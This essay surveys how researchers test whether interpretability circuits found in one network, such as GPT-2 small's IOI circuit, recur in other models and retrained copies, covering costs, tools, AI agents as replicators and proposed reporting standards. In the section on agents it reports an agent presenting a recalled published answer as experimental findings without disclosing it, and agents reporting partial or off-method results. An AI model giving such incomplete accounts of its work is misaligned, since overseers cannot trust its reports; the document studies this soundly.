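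Much of the effort goes into finding out that an experiment doesn't test what it seems to. Wang and colleagues describe an example in *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object*, a companion post to their paper. They disabled heads by substituting their average activity on IOI sentences, and disabling the heads that detect the repeated name appeared to do almost no harm. The average still contained the information that some name was repeated, though not which one, and the rest of the circuit could use that. They had to compute the average on sentences with no repeated name instead.

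Software is weakening this reason. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* used an automated search on Code Llama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. Miller's library also speeds up the search for important connections. But Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can find the right set of components without knowing what each one does. Working that out is still partly manual, and a convincing test on a new network often depends on it.

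### GPT-2 small as the easy choice

GPT-2 small was an ambitious choice in 2022. Wang and colleagues say they picked it over a toy model to learn about the difficulties of larger models, and because lessons from a real language model seemed more likely to carry over. They chose a less ambitious task, a behaviour they expected to be able to explain, and call this approach "streetlight interpretability".

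Later researchers had a different reason to use GPT-2 small: some of its circuits were already known, so they could check new results against them. Goodfire says it chose the greater-than task because its circuit is well characterised, and the IOI, greater-than and documentation circuits have become standard tests for automated searches.

The known answers are less reliable than they look. Miller and colleagues examined two tiny networks whose weights a program had set directly, so the correct circuits were known for certain. Three automated searches had seemed to recover those circuits poorly. But the people who ran the searches had defined the correct circuit by setting activity to zero, while the searches replaced activity with activity from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used replacement for both and had every search test connections instead of whole components, all three searches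 recovered the circuits perfectly. A researcher who judges a method only by whether it finds the published circuit in GPT-2 small could likewise mistake a difference in procedure for a failure of the method.

Researchers now have tools that work on more than one network. In his 2025 advice, Nanda recommends the TransformerLens software for studying many models at once and the Qwen3 family as a default choice of model. He still suggests GPT-2 small for a first exercise, so many newcomers probably start with it.

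### The pull of newer models

Nanda encouraged applicants early in 2025, in *MATS Applications Research Directions I'm Currently Excited*, to study "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. He wrote that these models seemed very important and were little understood. Some respondents to a survey by Mosbach and colleagues complained that interpretability results don't scale and have little effect on the most capable models. Biderman and colleagues add that companies' production needs push the field towards explaining why a finished model gave a certain output. A company with that goal has little reason to pay for a study of retrained copies of GPT-2.

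These pressures clearly exist, but they can't have been overwhelming, because most of the recent papers that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed still used fairly weak models. The team suspects that engineering problems were part of the cause. Laboratories with high-end processors can study models of up to about 70 billion weights, but a model with 530 billion needs about a terabyte of processor memory spread over many devices.

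A preference for newer models may explain why researchers don't go back to test an old finding in retrained copies of the original model, but it doesn't explain why a study would use only one new model.

### A less tidy result

A second network can make a paper harder to write because differences between the results may need a lot of explaining. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) looked in Pythia-70M and a Gemma model for circuits that handle sentences with a misleading beginning. It scored each circuit by its share of the full network's performance, where 1 is a perfect match. For one type of sentence, the circuit scored 3.48 in Pythia and 0.23 in Gemma, so the Pythia circuit greatly exaggerated the network's preference and the Gemma circuit left out most of it. The scores also depended on how many features the circuit included,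 so the gap doesn't show that the two networks work differently.

There is no documented case of a circuit researcher leaving out a second network to keep the story simple, though some might have a motive to, and this study reported its awkward numbers. Published comparisons have also told a clear story whether or not the networks agreed. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reported agreement, while *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a comparison of six networks by He and colleagues, reported differences. Selective reporting could still be common, since readers can't tell when a network was studied but left out.

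### Networks that can't do the task

Researchers can't find a mechanism for a task in a network that can't do the task. Pythia-70M couldn't do the IOI task, and GPT-2 small was too weak on Merullo and colleagues' colour task to be useful. The Edge Pruning study used a model with 13 billion weights partly because some abilities appear only in large models. Researchers therefore can't use many small networks to study the most interesting questions, even though small networks take the least computing power to study.

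Researchers can reasonably leave out a smaller network because it fails the task, but that rarely justifies leaving out a retrained copy. All five of the Stanford copies that He and colleagues tested did the IOI task almost perfectly. When a study includes no retrained copies, it is more likely because nobody has released any or because training them would cost too much.

### What reviewers ask for

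Reviewers could push researchers to test more networks, but there is little public evidence that they do. The IOI paper went to ICLR, a conference that posts its reviews online. In their summary, the chairs list two major concerns, a weak discussion of limitations and a few overstated claims. They ask for a rewrite that addresses these concerns, and don't ask for a second network.

The reviewers were careful in other ways. One questioned the order of averaging in the 87% score. Wang and colleagues replied that the order made no difference, but Miller's team later showed that it did. Someone who helped with the replies said the critical reviews had improved their opinion of peer review. We can't infer from one paper what reviewers usually request, but researchers could find out by studying ICLR's public reviews.

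### Replications outside journals

Researchers also post checks online without writing a paper. Under the companion post on the IOI circuit, one of the paper's authors reported a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which swaps in activity from other sentences wherever the proposed explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. The network kept 50% of its logit difference in one version of the test and 22% in a stricter version, with wide variation between sentences. Both figures are far below the paper's headline figure of 87%, and readers who see only that figure could easily miss them.

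*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* describes another informal check. Its author repeated the main results of work on networks trained to have few active connections, which should make their circuits easier to read. The author also found that the method for extracting those circuits can produce ones that weren't really in the original network.

One researcher spent three hours informally replicating parts of a paper on "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated data, and shared the results the day the paper came out. The same person repeated a different study with some of the training examples removed, and mentioned the result only in a comment on social media. Both papers were about how training changes a model's behaviour, which is usually quicker to check than a circuit. Still, these replications show that some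 researchers will recheck work for little credit if it takes only a few hours.

### Is multi-network work growing?

The number of studies that cover several networks is probably growing, but nobody has shown that they make up a growing share of the literature. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models in 2026, and Ma and Rui patched 14, whereas Wang and colleagues had earlier mapped their circuit in one. A recent benchmark also tests circuit-finding methods on a standard set of models. But the original studies of curve detectors and induction heads also covered several networks, so such comparisons aren't new.

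Mosbach and colleagues counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at two major language-processing conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023. With that much growth, we would expect more papers that study several networks even if researchers' habits hadn't changed. To detect a change in habits, someone would have to count the networks in each paper from one venue, year by year.

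## What does it cost to study several networks?

Retraining five copies of a network the size of GPT-2 small costs about $64 in rented processor time, far less than paying researchers to analyse them. Training five copies of a model with 8 billion weights, on as much text as companies use, would cost about $7 million.

Researchers have to train the copies, search each one for the mechanism, train a transcoder or similar tool for it if their method needs one, and spend time checking and interpreting the results. They can skip training the copies by using ones that someone else has released, but they still have to do the rest for every network.

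### Training a copy

A common rule gives the approximate number of arithmetic operations needed to train a language model:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

For each token, making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. These estimates leave out some of the work in the attention layers, which grows with the length of the text.

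Bali and colleagues trained their copies of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, on 9 billion tokens. Each copy therefore took about

6 × (1.24 × 10⁸) × (9 × 10⁹) ≈ 6.7 × 10¹⁸ operations

A modern GPU, the type of processor used for training, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the rated maximum of Nvidia's H100. At that speed, training one copy takes a little under five hours.

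EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses the lower price. Using the advertised price would raise each cost by about 29%.

| Network | Training tokens | GPU-hours per copy | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
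| GPT-2 small | 9 billion | 4.7 | $13 | $64 |
| Pythia-160M | 300 billion | 200 | $550 | $2,700 |
| Pythia-410M | 300 billion | 510 | $1,400 | $7,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300 billion | 8,600 | $24,000 | $118,000 |
| 8-billion-weight model | 15 trillion | 500,000 | $1.4 million | $6.9 million |

The network in the last row is roughly the scale of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Training one copy takes over 100,000 times as much computing as training the GPT-2 small copy, and would occupy 1,000 GPUs for three weeks.

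Much of that cost comes from the amount of training text. Training an 8-billion-weight model on 300 billion tokens, the amount used for the Pythia models, would take 10,000 GPU-hours, so five copies would cost about $137,000. These copies would be enough to study how much networks of this size vary with the random seed, but they would be less capable than Llama-3-8B and might lack a circuit found in it.

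The GPT-2 small copies are cheap partly because they were trained on only 9 billion tokens. The arrangement of heads in their circuits could be temporary, because heads can change roles later in training, as one of Pythia-160M's name movers did at about 30 billion tokens.

Actual costs will be higher than these estimates because small networks often leave part of a GPU idle, and researchers also pay for failed runs, tests of different settings and storage. By the same estimation rule, training all 1,210 of Bali and colleagues' networks would have cost less than $3,600, even if each of the smaller ones had been as large as GPT-2 small. Yet Bali and colleagues report that budget and resources influenced the sizes they chose.

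Some copies may also be unusual. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude from the PolyPythias models that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. A team with only two copies would struggle to tell which was typical.

GPU prices have risen too. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the hourly price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and GPUs for short-term rental had sold out. Newer processors aren't necessarily cheaper for this work. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, so a B200 would have to finish the job about 3.5 times as fast as an H100 rented at the October price to save money.

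### Retrained copies that anyone can use

Several teams have already paid for sets of retrained copies and released them:

| Set | Networks | Copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | BERT-base, about 110 million weights | 25 |
| Stanford's Mistral models | GPT-2 small (124 million) and GPT-2 medium (about 355 million) | 5 |
| PolyPythias | Pythia with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights | 10 |
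| Bali and colleagues' networks | 24 small GPT-style designs and two versions of GPT-2 small | 50 of each small design; 5 of each GPT-2 small version |

*The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes 25 copies of BERT, the largest such set for a standard language model. BERT reads whole sentences at once, so researchers can't use these copies to test whether a circuit for predicting the next word recurs in models like GPT-2. Checkpoints from partway through training are available for only five of the copies.

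PolyPythias is more useful for that purpose. *pythia 160m seed1*, a page from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, states that every model in the set trained on 300 billion tokens. By the rule above, the 45 new runs would cost about $21,000 at current prices, with the nine largest accounting for about 60% of that. Researchers can avoid this cost by downloading the copies.

EleutherAI has also released extra copies of Pythia-160M that read the text in the same order as the original and differ from it only in their starting weights. If a circuit varies as much among these as among the ordinary copies, the order of the text probably isn't the main cause of the variation.

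Every network in these sets has fewer than half a billion weights. Bali and colleagues mention another project, Parc, which has six seeds for each of three designs, including Mamba. But these sets don't include retrained copies of the larger models in which many interesting abilities appear. For example, the two Gemma models with a clear newline effect on rhymes have 9 billion and 27 billion weights.

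Extending PolyPythias to larger models would cost much less than training another copy of a commercial model. Training nine more copies of Pythia-6.9B would take about 78,000 GPU-hours, or $213,000. That is too expensive for most individual studies, but many teams could use the results.

### Searching each copy

Once researchers have a copy of a network, the amount of computation they need to search for a circuit depends mostly on whether they test connections one at a time or estimate all their effects together.

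In GPT-2 small, each head has three inputs (its queries, keys and values) and each MLP has one. Each input can receive information from the original tokens and from every earlier component. Adding the connections to the final output gives

31,320 into heads + 1,014 into MLPs + 157 into the output = 32,491 connections

To patch every connection individually, researchers need one forward pass (a single run of the network from input to prediction) per connection for each pair of sentences. With 256 pairs, that comes to about 8.3 million forward passes.

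Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside the network. The estimate for a connection from component u to component v is

effect ≈ (difference in u's activity between the two sentences) × (sensitivity of the score to v's input)

For example, if u's activity differs by 2 units and each unit at v raises the score by 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. One forward pass on each sentence in a pair and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every connection. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so 256 pairs need the equivalent of 1,024 forward passes, about 8,000 times fewer than patching each connection separately.

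The estimate can be wrong because it assumes the effect grows in a straight line. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the sensitivity at several points between the two sentences. With five points, it would need about as much computing as 17 forward passes for each pair of sentences, which is still very little.

The difference matters more in larger models. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, has about 1.6 million connections, 49 times as many as GPT-2 small. If it has 8 billion weights, each forward pass also takes about 65 times as much computation. Patching every connection would therefore take about 3,200 times as much computation as in GPT-2 small, while the gradient method would take about 65 times as much.

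Even the slow method costs far less than training a large model. Patching all 1.6 million connections for 256 pairs of 16-token sentences would take about 73 GPU-hours, or $200, at the speed assumed for training. Short sentences use a GPU much less efficiently, so the cost could be many times higher, but it would still be far less than the $1.4 million for training one copy.

### One method on six model families

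Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe CircuitKIT, a software library that runs 13 search methods with the same few commands. They first timed six of these methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, including the time to test the finished circuit. They also compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with 15 heads from the published circuit.

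| Method | How it searches | Time | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient estimate | 66 seconds | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | Gradients averaged along a straight path | 87 seconds | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | Gradients averaged along a path that adapts to the model | 140 seconds | 10 of 15 |
| ACDC | Testing connections one at a time | 3,322 seconds | 2 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | Learning which components to keep | 63 seconds | 5 of 15 |
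| CD-T | Tracing the relevant part of each component's activity | 25 seconds | 0 of 15 |

ACDC's low score is partly unfair, because Seth and colleagues had to force its results into a circuit of fixed size. CD-T's result is more worrying, because the method chose none of the published heads, yet its circuit reproduced the network's behaviour well, mostly by using MLPs. Anyone who searched one network with CD-T and another with EAP-IG could easily conclude that the two networks work differently.

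Seth and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on the IOI and greater-than tasks in models from six families, changing only the model's name. All 12 combinations worked. The table gives the IOI results. A score of 1 means the circuit fully reproduces the network's preference for the right name. One test replaces the activity of the components outside the circuit with activity from an altered sentence, and the other sets it to zero.

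| Model | Altered activity outside the circuit | Zero activity outside the circuit | Compared with a random circuit of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.70 | 2.1 times as good |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.91 | 0.54 | 3.4 times |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.00 | 0.35 | 7.2 times |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.2 times |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.80 | No ratio, because the random circuit scored zero or less |
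| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 3.2 times |

Each search took between 86 and 366 seconds across the 12 combinations. At $2.74 an hour, the slowest search would cost 28 cents, and searching all 12 combinations once would cost less than $4. Computing costs therefore don't justify searching only one network for models of up to about 3 billion weights.

The results are weaker evidence of shared mechanisms than the first column suggests. In Llama-3.2-1B, the circuit kept 371 of the model's 528 heads and MLPs (70%), so a high score isn't very surprising. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit was only slightly better than the same number of randomly chosen components.

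The score also compares the circuit with the whole network, so it can be high even when the network does the task badly. This is a concern for the greater-than task, because the standard test fails on Llama-3-8B, and Llama-3.2-1B splits years into the same tokens. Seth and colleagues report a score of 1.00 for the smaller model's circuit, but not how often the model gave a valid year. Researchers should check that first, and CircuitKIT includes such a check for datasets that users supply.

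Across three random samples of sentences, the circuits found in each model overlapped by 80% to 92%. Only the analysis seed varied, so this overlap doesn't show whether retrained copies of a model would have similar circuits. Researchers could presumably test that just as easily by giving CircuitKIT the names of the PolyPythias models.

### A transcoder for each copy

Methods that use transcoders take extra work because researchers generally need to train a new transcoder for each network. Two networks can store the same information along different internal directions, so a transcoder trained on one may produce nonsense on the other.

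Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small gives a rough idea of the price. It has 589,824 features, or 49,152 per layer. Each layer needs one set of weights to read the network's activity, and another set for every layer whose MLP output it predicts. With 12 layers, that makes 12 reading sets and 12 + 11 + … + 1 = 78 writing sets. Each set has 49,152 × 768 weights, because GPT-2 small stores 768 numbers per token:

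(12 + 78) × 49,152 × 768 ≈ 3.4 billion weights

The transcoder is therefore about 27 times the size of GPT-2 small. But Goodfire trained it on only 100 million tokens, so by the same rule, training it took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a third of the number needed to train a copy of GPT-2 small, and costs about $4.

The actual cost would again be higher, because researchers usually have to try several settings, and fitting billions of weights into a GPU's memory can slow training. The cost also rises quickly with depth. A cross-layer transcoder for 32 layers needs 528 writing sets instead of 78, and each set is larger if the network stores more numbers per token. For large models, training a transcoder for every copy could be expensive, but it would still cost much less than training the copies on trillions of tokens.

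### The researcher's time

Labour is harder to price because researchers rarely record their hours. In one of the few measurements, by Bai and colleagues, human experts took an average of 2.2 hours to evaluate a finished interpretability project, including rerunning the code and testing whether the findings generalised. At any normal research salary, that time costs more than training a copy of GPT-2 small.

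It is also much less work than mapping a circuit. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, say that circuit analysis has typically taken several researchers a substantial amount of time and that human expertise is a bottleneck. CircuitKIT ranks components without interpreting them, so it doesn't remove this work.

Preparing the sentences can also take time. The two sentences in a pair must usually have the same number of tokens, and a pair that matches in one model family may not match in another. CircuitKIT drops mismatched pairs automatically, and in one test it removed 69 of 334. This saves work, but two families may then be tested on different sentences.

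### AI agents as replicators

AI agents could do much of this work, and some can already carry out a study from a short description. In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a system of agents that propose a hypothesis, run experiments, check the results and revise the study if necessary. They tested it on 16 recent papers about how AI models work. The system received each paper's claim, but not the paper or its code, and had to design its own experiments.

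Three human experts scored how reliably the system, also called Mechanist, did this. It scored 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for running the experiments and 87% for analysing the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, scored about 9 to 13 percentage points lower.

These scores grade how well the work was done, so 87% is not the share of findings that held up. In one experiment, Claude Code steered the model with a different method from the one called for. In another, it picked a steering strength without testing alternatives. If a finding failed to appear in a second network after mistakes like these, nobody could tell whether the network or the agent was responsible.

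Mechanist also tested one of its own discoveries on several networks. In Pythia-1B, it found a head that helps the model report what another person believes. Disabling the head reduced accuracy on such questions from 86% to 34%, but hardly affected accuracy on questions about what is true when someone believes otherwise. Mechanist then found heads with similar roles in Pythia-2.8B and in OLMo models. Mengru Wang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is general across model families, but two families are limited evidence for that. The study does show that an agent can include other networks from the start, when the extra work takes little human time.

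Agents still run into routine technical problems. Across Bai and colleagues' 30 projects, 20 of them produced by agents, checks on whether the code ran properly failed 60% of the time on average. Common causes were missing software, trouble loading models, and arrays of numbers with the wrong shape, for example because the code expected a different arrangement of attention heads. Moving a study to a new model family is likely to cause these problems. The agents often noticed such errors and fixed them in the next step.

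Errors that don't stop the code are more dangerous. In one project, an agent reported that its circuit's outputs had a correlation of 0.66 with the full network's. A second agent repeated the work and got 0.72. The first agent had used only some of the examples. The discrepancy is small, but someone comparing two networks could mistake it for a real difference between them.

Agents can also help catch errors. Bai and colleagues' checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, and 51 others that the experts had missed. Agents are much better at this when they can repeat the experiment than when they can only read the paper. When Bai and colleagues' agent could read the documents but not run the code, its agreement with the experts fell from above 80% to about 45%.

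### Remembering the published circuit

An agent may also appear to replicate a finding when it is repeating an answer from its training data. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, about the IOI circuit. Without running any experiments, it correctly listed the three main name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by layer and number, and explained what they do.

This was a problem for their main experiment, in which the same model had to work out the roles of heads in six published circuits. The agent received a list of each circuit's components and could run its own tests, making about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones. It never mentioned that it recognised the IOI task, and it rarely used the original paper's terms, so people reading its reports probably would not have suspected that it knew the answer.

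To find out whether the agent was using its evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

If the agent relied only on memory, its accuracy would stay about the same as α rose from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell sharply once α passed 0.7, so the agent was using the evidence to some extent. At lower noise levels, accuracy hardly fell, which could mean that the agent was filling gaps from memory or that it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

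Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's tests didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An evaluation that counted every disagreement with the published answer as a mistake would have penalised the agent for noticing a real problem.

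Using retrained copies would make it much less of a problem that agents can recall published answers. In a new copy of GPT-2 small, the name movers would be in different positions, so an agent that named head 9.9 from memory would probably be wrong. The Stanford copies are less suitable, because He and colleagues have published which heads matter in them and newer models may have learned the list. A new copy costs about $13 to train, so it would be affordable to make one for each evaluation. An agent could still guess that the copy contains name movers, so it would need to be required to identify the specific heads and support its answer with experiments.

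## What reporting standards have been proposed?

The proposed standards range from naming the networks a claim is based on to showing that a circuit recurs in retrained copies of a network before anyone relies on that circuit. Only the more demanding standards test whether a mechanism exists in another network; the others mostly test the method used to find it. No journal or conference appears to require any of them.

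| Proposal | What varies | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Name the networks and record the details | Nothing | How far the evidence reaches |
| Report how much a circuit changes between searches | Example sentences, search settings or analysis seed | Whether a method gives a consistent answer in one network |
| Compare methods on a shared set of models | Size, model family and task | Whether a method works on more than one model |
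| Look for the finding in many models | Whatever the researchers choose, including the training seed | Which other mechanisms produce the same behaviour |
| Require stability across retrained copies | Training seed | Whether the mechanism depends on one training run |

### Naming the networks

A paper can state which networks it studied in one sentence. Using Trott's axes of correspondence, researchers could also state which properties they expect to carry over to other networks. For example, they might expect a type of attention head to form at the same point in training, but not necessarily in the same layer.

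*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) recommends more complete records. For widely studied networks, its examples include tracking published checkpoints and training logs, and documenting the data, design and random seeds. For each experiment, researchers would report the exact intervention, thresholds, data and code in a fixed format so that outsiders could recalculate the results. Such a record might have reduced the work Miller's team had to do to investigate the 87% score for the IOI circuit.

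A paper can report its training seed and still have evidence from only one network, because recording a seed does not require training networks with different seeds.

The same proposal includes a control that does change the network. Researchers scramble its weights, repeat the analysis, and reject their explanation if it still seems to fit. The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, point to recent work in which popular methods gave plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

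### How much a circuit changes between searches

Barez and colleagues propose a score for how consistently a method finds the same thing. Researchers train or apply the method K times with different seeds and average the similarity of every pair of results:

agreement = (1 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ Align(Fᵢ, Fⱼ), summed over all i ≠ j

Fᵢ is the set of features or circuits from run i, and Align measures how similar two sets are. If the three pairs from three runs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the agreement is 0.8. The runs differ in their analysis seeds, so even a hundred runs may involve only one network. The checklist by Bai and colleagues has separate items for stability over repeated runs and the test on a new model.

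Méloux, Portet and Peyrard make the most detailed proposal of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. Researchers want to know which connections matter for all sentences of a certain type, but they can test only some of those sentences. Unlike pollsters, they rarely publish a margin of error.

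To measure how much a circuit depends on the sample, they use a standard statistical technique called the bootstrap:

1. Draw sentences at random from the original dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, until the new dataset is as large as the old one. Some sentences will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Search for the circuit again using the new dataset.
3. Repeat this to get 100 circuits.
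4. Compare every pair of circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

They ran this on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than and subject–verb agreement. They also tried new sentences of the same type and reworded prompts. The last column shows how often the circuit alone gave a different answer from the full network.

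| Change to the sentences | Average Jaccard index | Circuit disagrees with network |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the originals | 0.561 | 44% |
| New sentences of the same type | 0.790 | 30% |
| Rewording | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of 100 connections each with an index of 0.561 share about 72 connections. Oddly, resampling old sentences changed the circuits more than using new ones did. This may be partly because a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original sentences, so it holds less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The rewording figures leave out subject–verb agreement, so they aren't fully comparable with the others.

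Search settings also affected which circuit was found. For greater-than in the instruction-following Llama model, changing two settings produced a circuit of 10 connections instead of 28. Their index of 0.086 means the two circuits shared three connections, yet both matched the full network on about 80% of examples. The IOI results for that model are less informative because every setting produced a circuit that failed to match the network on at least 69% of examples, so none described the mechanism well.

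Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Researchers could still publish a circuit that fell short, but with a warning. Méloux and colleagues describe the threshold as tentative, and their own circuits would on average fall below it. Running 100 searches for this test would cost less than $30, even at the slowest search time measured for CircuitKIT.

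Large circuits can pass the threshold because they overlap by chance. If two circuits each keep a random 90% of a network's connections, their index will be about 0.82, which is a pass. Researchers would therefore also need to report the circuit's size and the index for random circuits of that size. The index can also be too strict. It weights all connections equally, so a circuit whose important connections stay the same could fail because its trivial ones change.

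Another paper from the same 2026 conference, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, presents a search method that substantially reduces the variation from resampling. Variation from rewording is harder to reduce, because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. The paper concludes that no single circuit can explain a task that people can phrase in countless ways. This seems to conflict with the high index for rewording above, although the two studies may have reworded their prompts to different degrees. Either way, a paper should list its sentence templates as well as its networks.

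Méloux and colleagues varied the data and the method but not the training seed, so a circuit could have a perfect index in GPT-2 small and still be missing from every copy retrained with a different seed.

### Benchmarks with several models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which researchers routinely test their methods on several models. Its four tasks are IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. It includes GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth model to do the IOI task with a circuit they had chosen in advance, so they know the correct circuit for that model.

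For the circuit-finding part of the benchmark, they score each circuit as

f = (score of circuit − score of empty circuit) / (score of full network − score of empty circuit)

The scores are logit differences, and the empty circuit is the network with every component replaced. If the full network scores 4, the circuit 3 and the empty circuit 0, then f is 0.75. They calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. One of their two measures is how far f is from 1 across that range, so researchers can't improve their result by choosing the size at which their circuit looks best. A hidden set of test sentences, with names that don't appear in the public sentences, makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

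The benchmark has four tasks and four public models, but not every combination is useful. GPT-2 small got 92% of the IOI sentences right but no more than 10% on any other task, so a circuit found in it for the other tasks would mean little.

*MIB* includes models of different sizes and families, but only one copy of each public model. It also ranks methods rather than testing findings, so a method could do well on every model while finding a different mechanism in each. When a finding is tested on a new network, *MIB* is most useful for interpreting failures. If a method does badly on Llama-3.1-8B in the benchmark, its failure to find a particular circuit in that model is weak evidence that the circuit is absent.

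### Robustness checks in many models

Chughtai and colleagues recommend "robustness checks" in many models for anyone who wants to know all the mechanisms behind a behaviour. They had found only two of the six possible circuits in their first network for combining rearrangements. They trained copies from different seeds and also varied the hidden layer's width from 32 to 256 units. Among the networks that learned the task, width had no noticeable effect on which circuits they used.

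If the second network uses a different circuit, that adds an entry to the list of possible mechanisms, whereas in an ordinary replication it would be a failure. Chughtai and colleagues hope the list could grow into a periodic table of mechanisms, and they think it might later help people who audit models.

They didn't specify how many models to test or what result would count as a pass. As a first project, they suggested looking for the IOI circuit in the MultiBERTs, although BERT isn't well suited to that test. Three years later, he and colleagues did something similar with Stanford's copies of GPT-2 small.

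### Stability as a condition for trust

Bali and colleagues argue that a circuit that isn't stable across copies of a model may be an accident of one training run. They call this stability a prerequisite for "scalable oversight", the supervision of AI systems that people can't check directly.

They give a medical example in which researchers train a model on data about a disease and find the circuit behind its diagnoses. The researchers might treat that circuit as a clue to the biology. But if retrained copies make equally good diagnoses in other ways, the circuit may reflect the random seed used in training more than the disease.

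The condition makes sense for that kind of claim but is too strict for an audit of one released model. Bali and colleagues also don't say how much stability is enough. Given how their scores behave, a threshold would need a fixed set of prompts and a chance baseline.

### How many copies are enough?

Suppose researchers retrain a network n times and find the mechanism in every copy. Some copies that they didn't train might still lack it. If p is the share of all possible copies that lack it, the chance that n random copies all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on p with 95% confidence:

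p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Copies tested, all with the mechanism | Up to this share could lack it | A set of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | A single new copy |
| 5 | 45% | Stanford's copies of GPT-2 small |
| 9 | 28% | Trott's copies of Pythia at each size |
| 25 | 11% | MultiBERTs |
| 50 | 6% | Bali and colleagues' copies of each small design |
| 59 | 5% | None of the sets described above |

The number of copies to test depends on the claim. If every tested copy has the mechanism, five is the smallest number that supports "most copies have this mechanism", because four leave open the possibility that 53% of all copies lack it. A claim about at least 95% of copies requires testing 59. If one of ten tested copies lacked the mechanism, the upper bound on the share of all copies that lack it would rise from 26% to 39%.

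The same calculation applies to mechanisms that never appear. Chughtai and colleagues wrote that they had eventually seen all the mechanisms for their task. But the largest of the six representations never appeared in 50 copies, so up to 6% of copies could still use it.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The copies are independent, random draws from one population, which means nobody chose the seeds or left out runs that went badly.
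- Researchers decided what would count as the mechanism before they looked for it.
- The test doesn't report the mechanism in copies that lack it. With a lenient enough test, 59 successes out of 59 would mean nothing.

Researchers shouldn't count the network where they discovered the mechanism towards n. They are studying the mechanism because that network has it, so the network could not have failed the test.

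The bounds also don't apply to other families. Results from even 59 copies of GPT-2 small apply only to networks with that design, data and training recipe. For modular addition, changing the attention design was enough to replace the Clock procedure with the Pizza procedure. Testing one model from each of ten families wouldn't justify quoting the 26% bound either, because the available families aren't a random sample of any population. They are also hardly independent, since developers borrow one another's designs and train on overlapping text.

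Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, already has a norm of this kind. Researchers usually train each program from several random seeds and report the average score and its spread, because one lucky run can make a method look much better than it is. Many papers still use only three to five seeds, so the norm doesn't guarantee a large sample. It is easier to follow in reinforcement learning than in interpretability, because scores are single numbers that can be averaged. In interpretability, researchers have to find the mechanism again in each network and decide whether it is the same one.

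### Places to publish a retest

Two venues made room for this work in 2026. The BlackboxNLP Reproducibility Challenge invited researchers to re-examine published interpretability results under four themes:

- strengthening the baselines that a method has to beat
- removing parts of a method to see which ones matter
- testing whether findings hold for other models, tasks or software
- using other measures of success, including human judgement.

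The workshop's organisers asked for tests on other models only under the third theme, and an entry could satisfy that theme with a new task on the same network. They encouraged random baselines and effect sizes, and welcomed negative results, writing that this kind of work is usually hard to publish. Entries had a six-page limit and double-blind review, and were due at the end of July for the workshop in Budapest in late October. No list of accepted entries is readily available, so it isn't yet clear how many tested another network.

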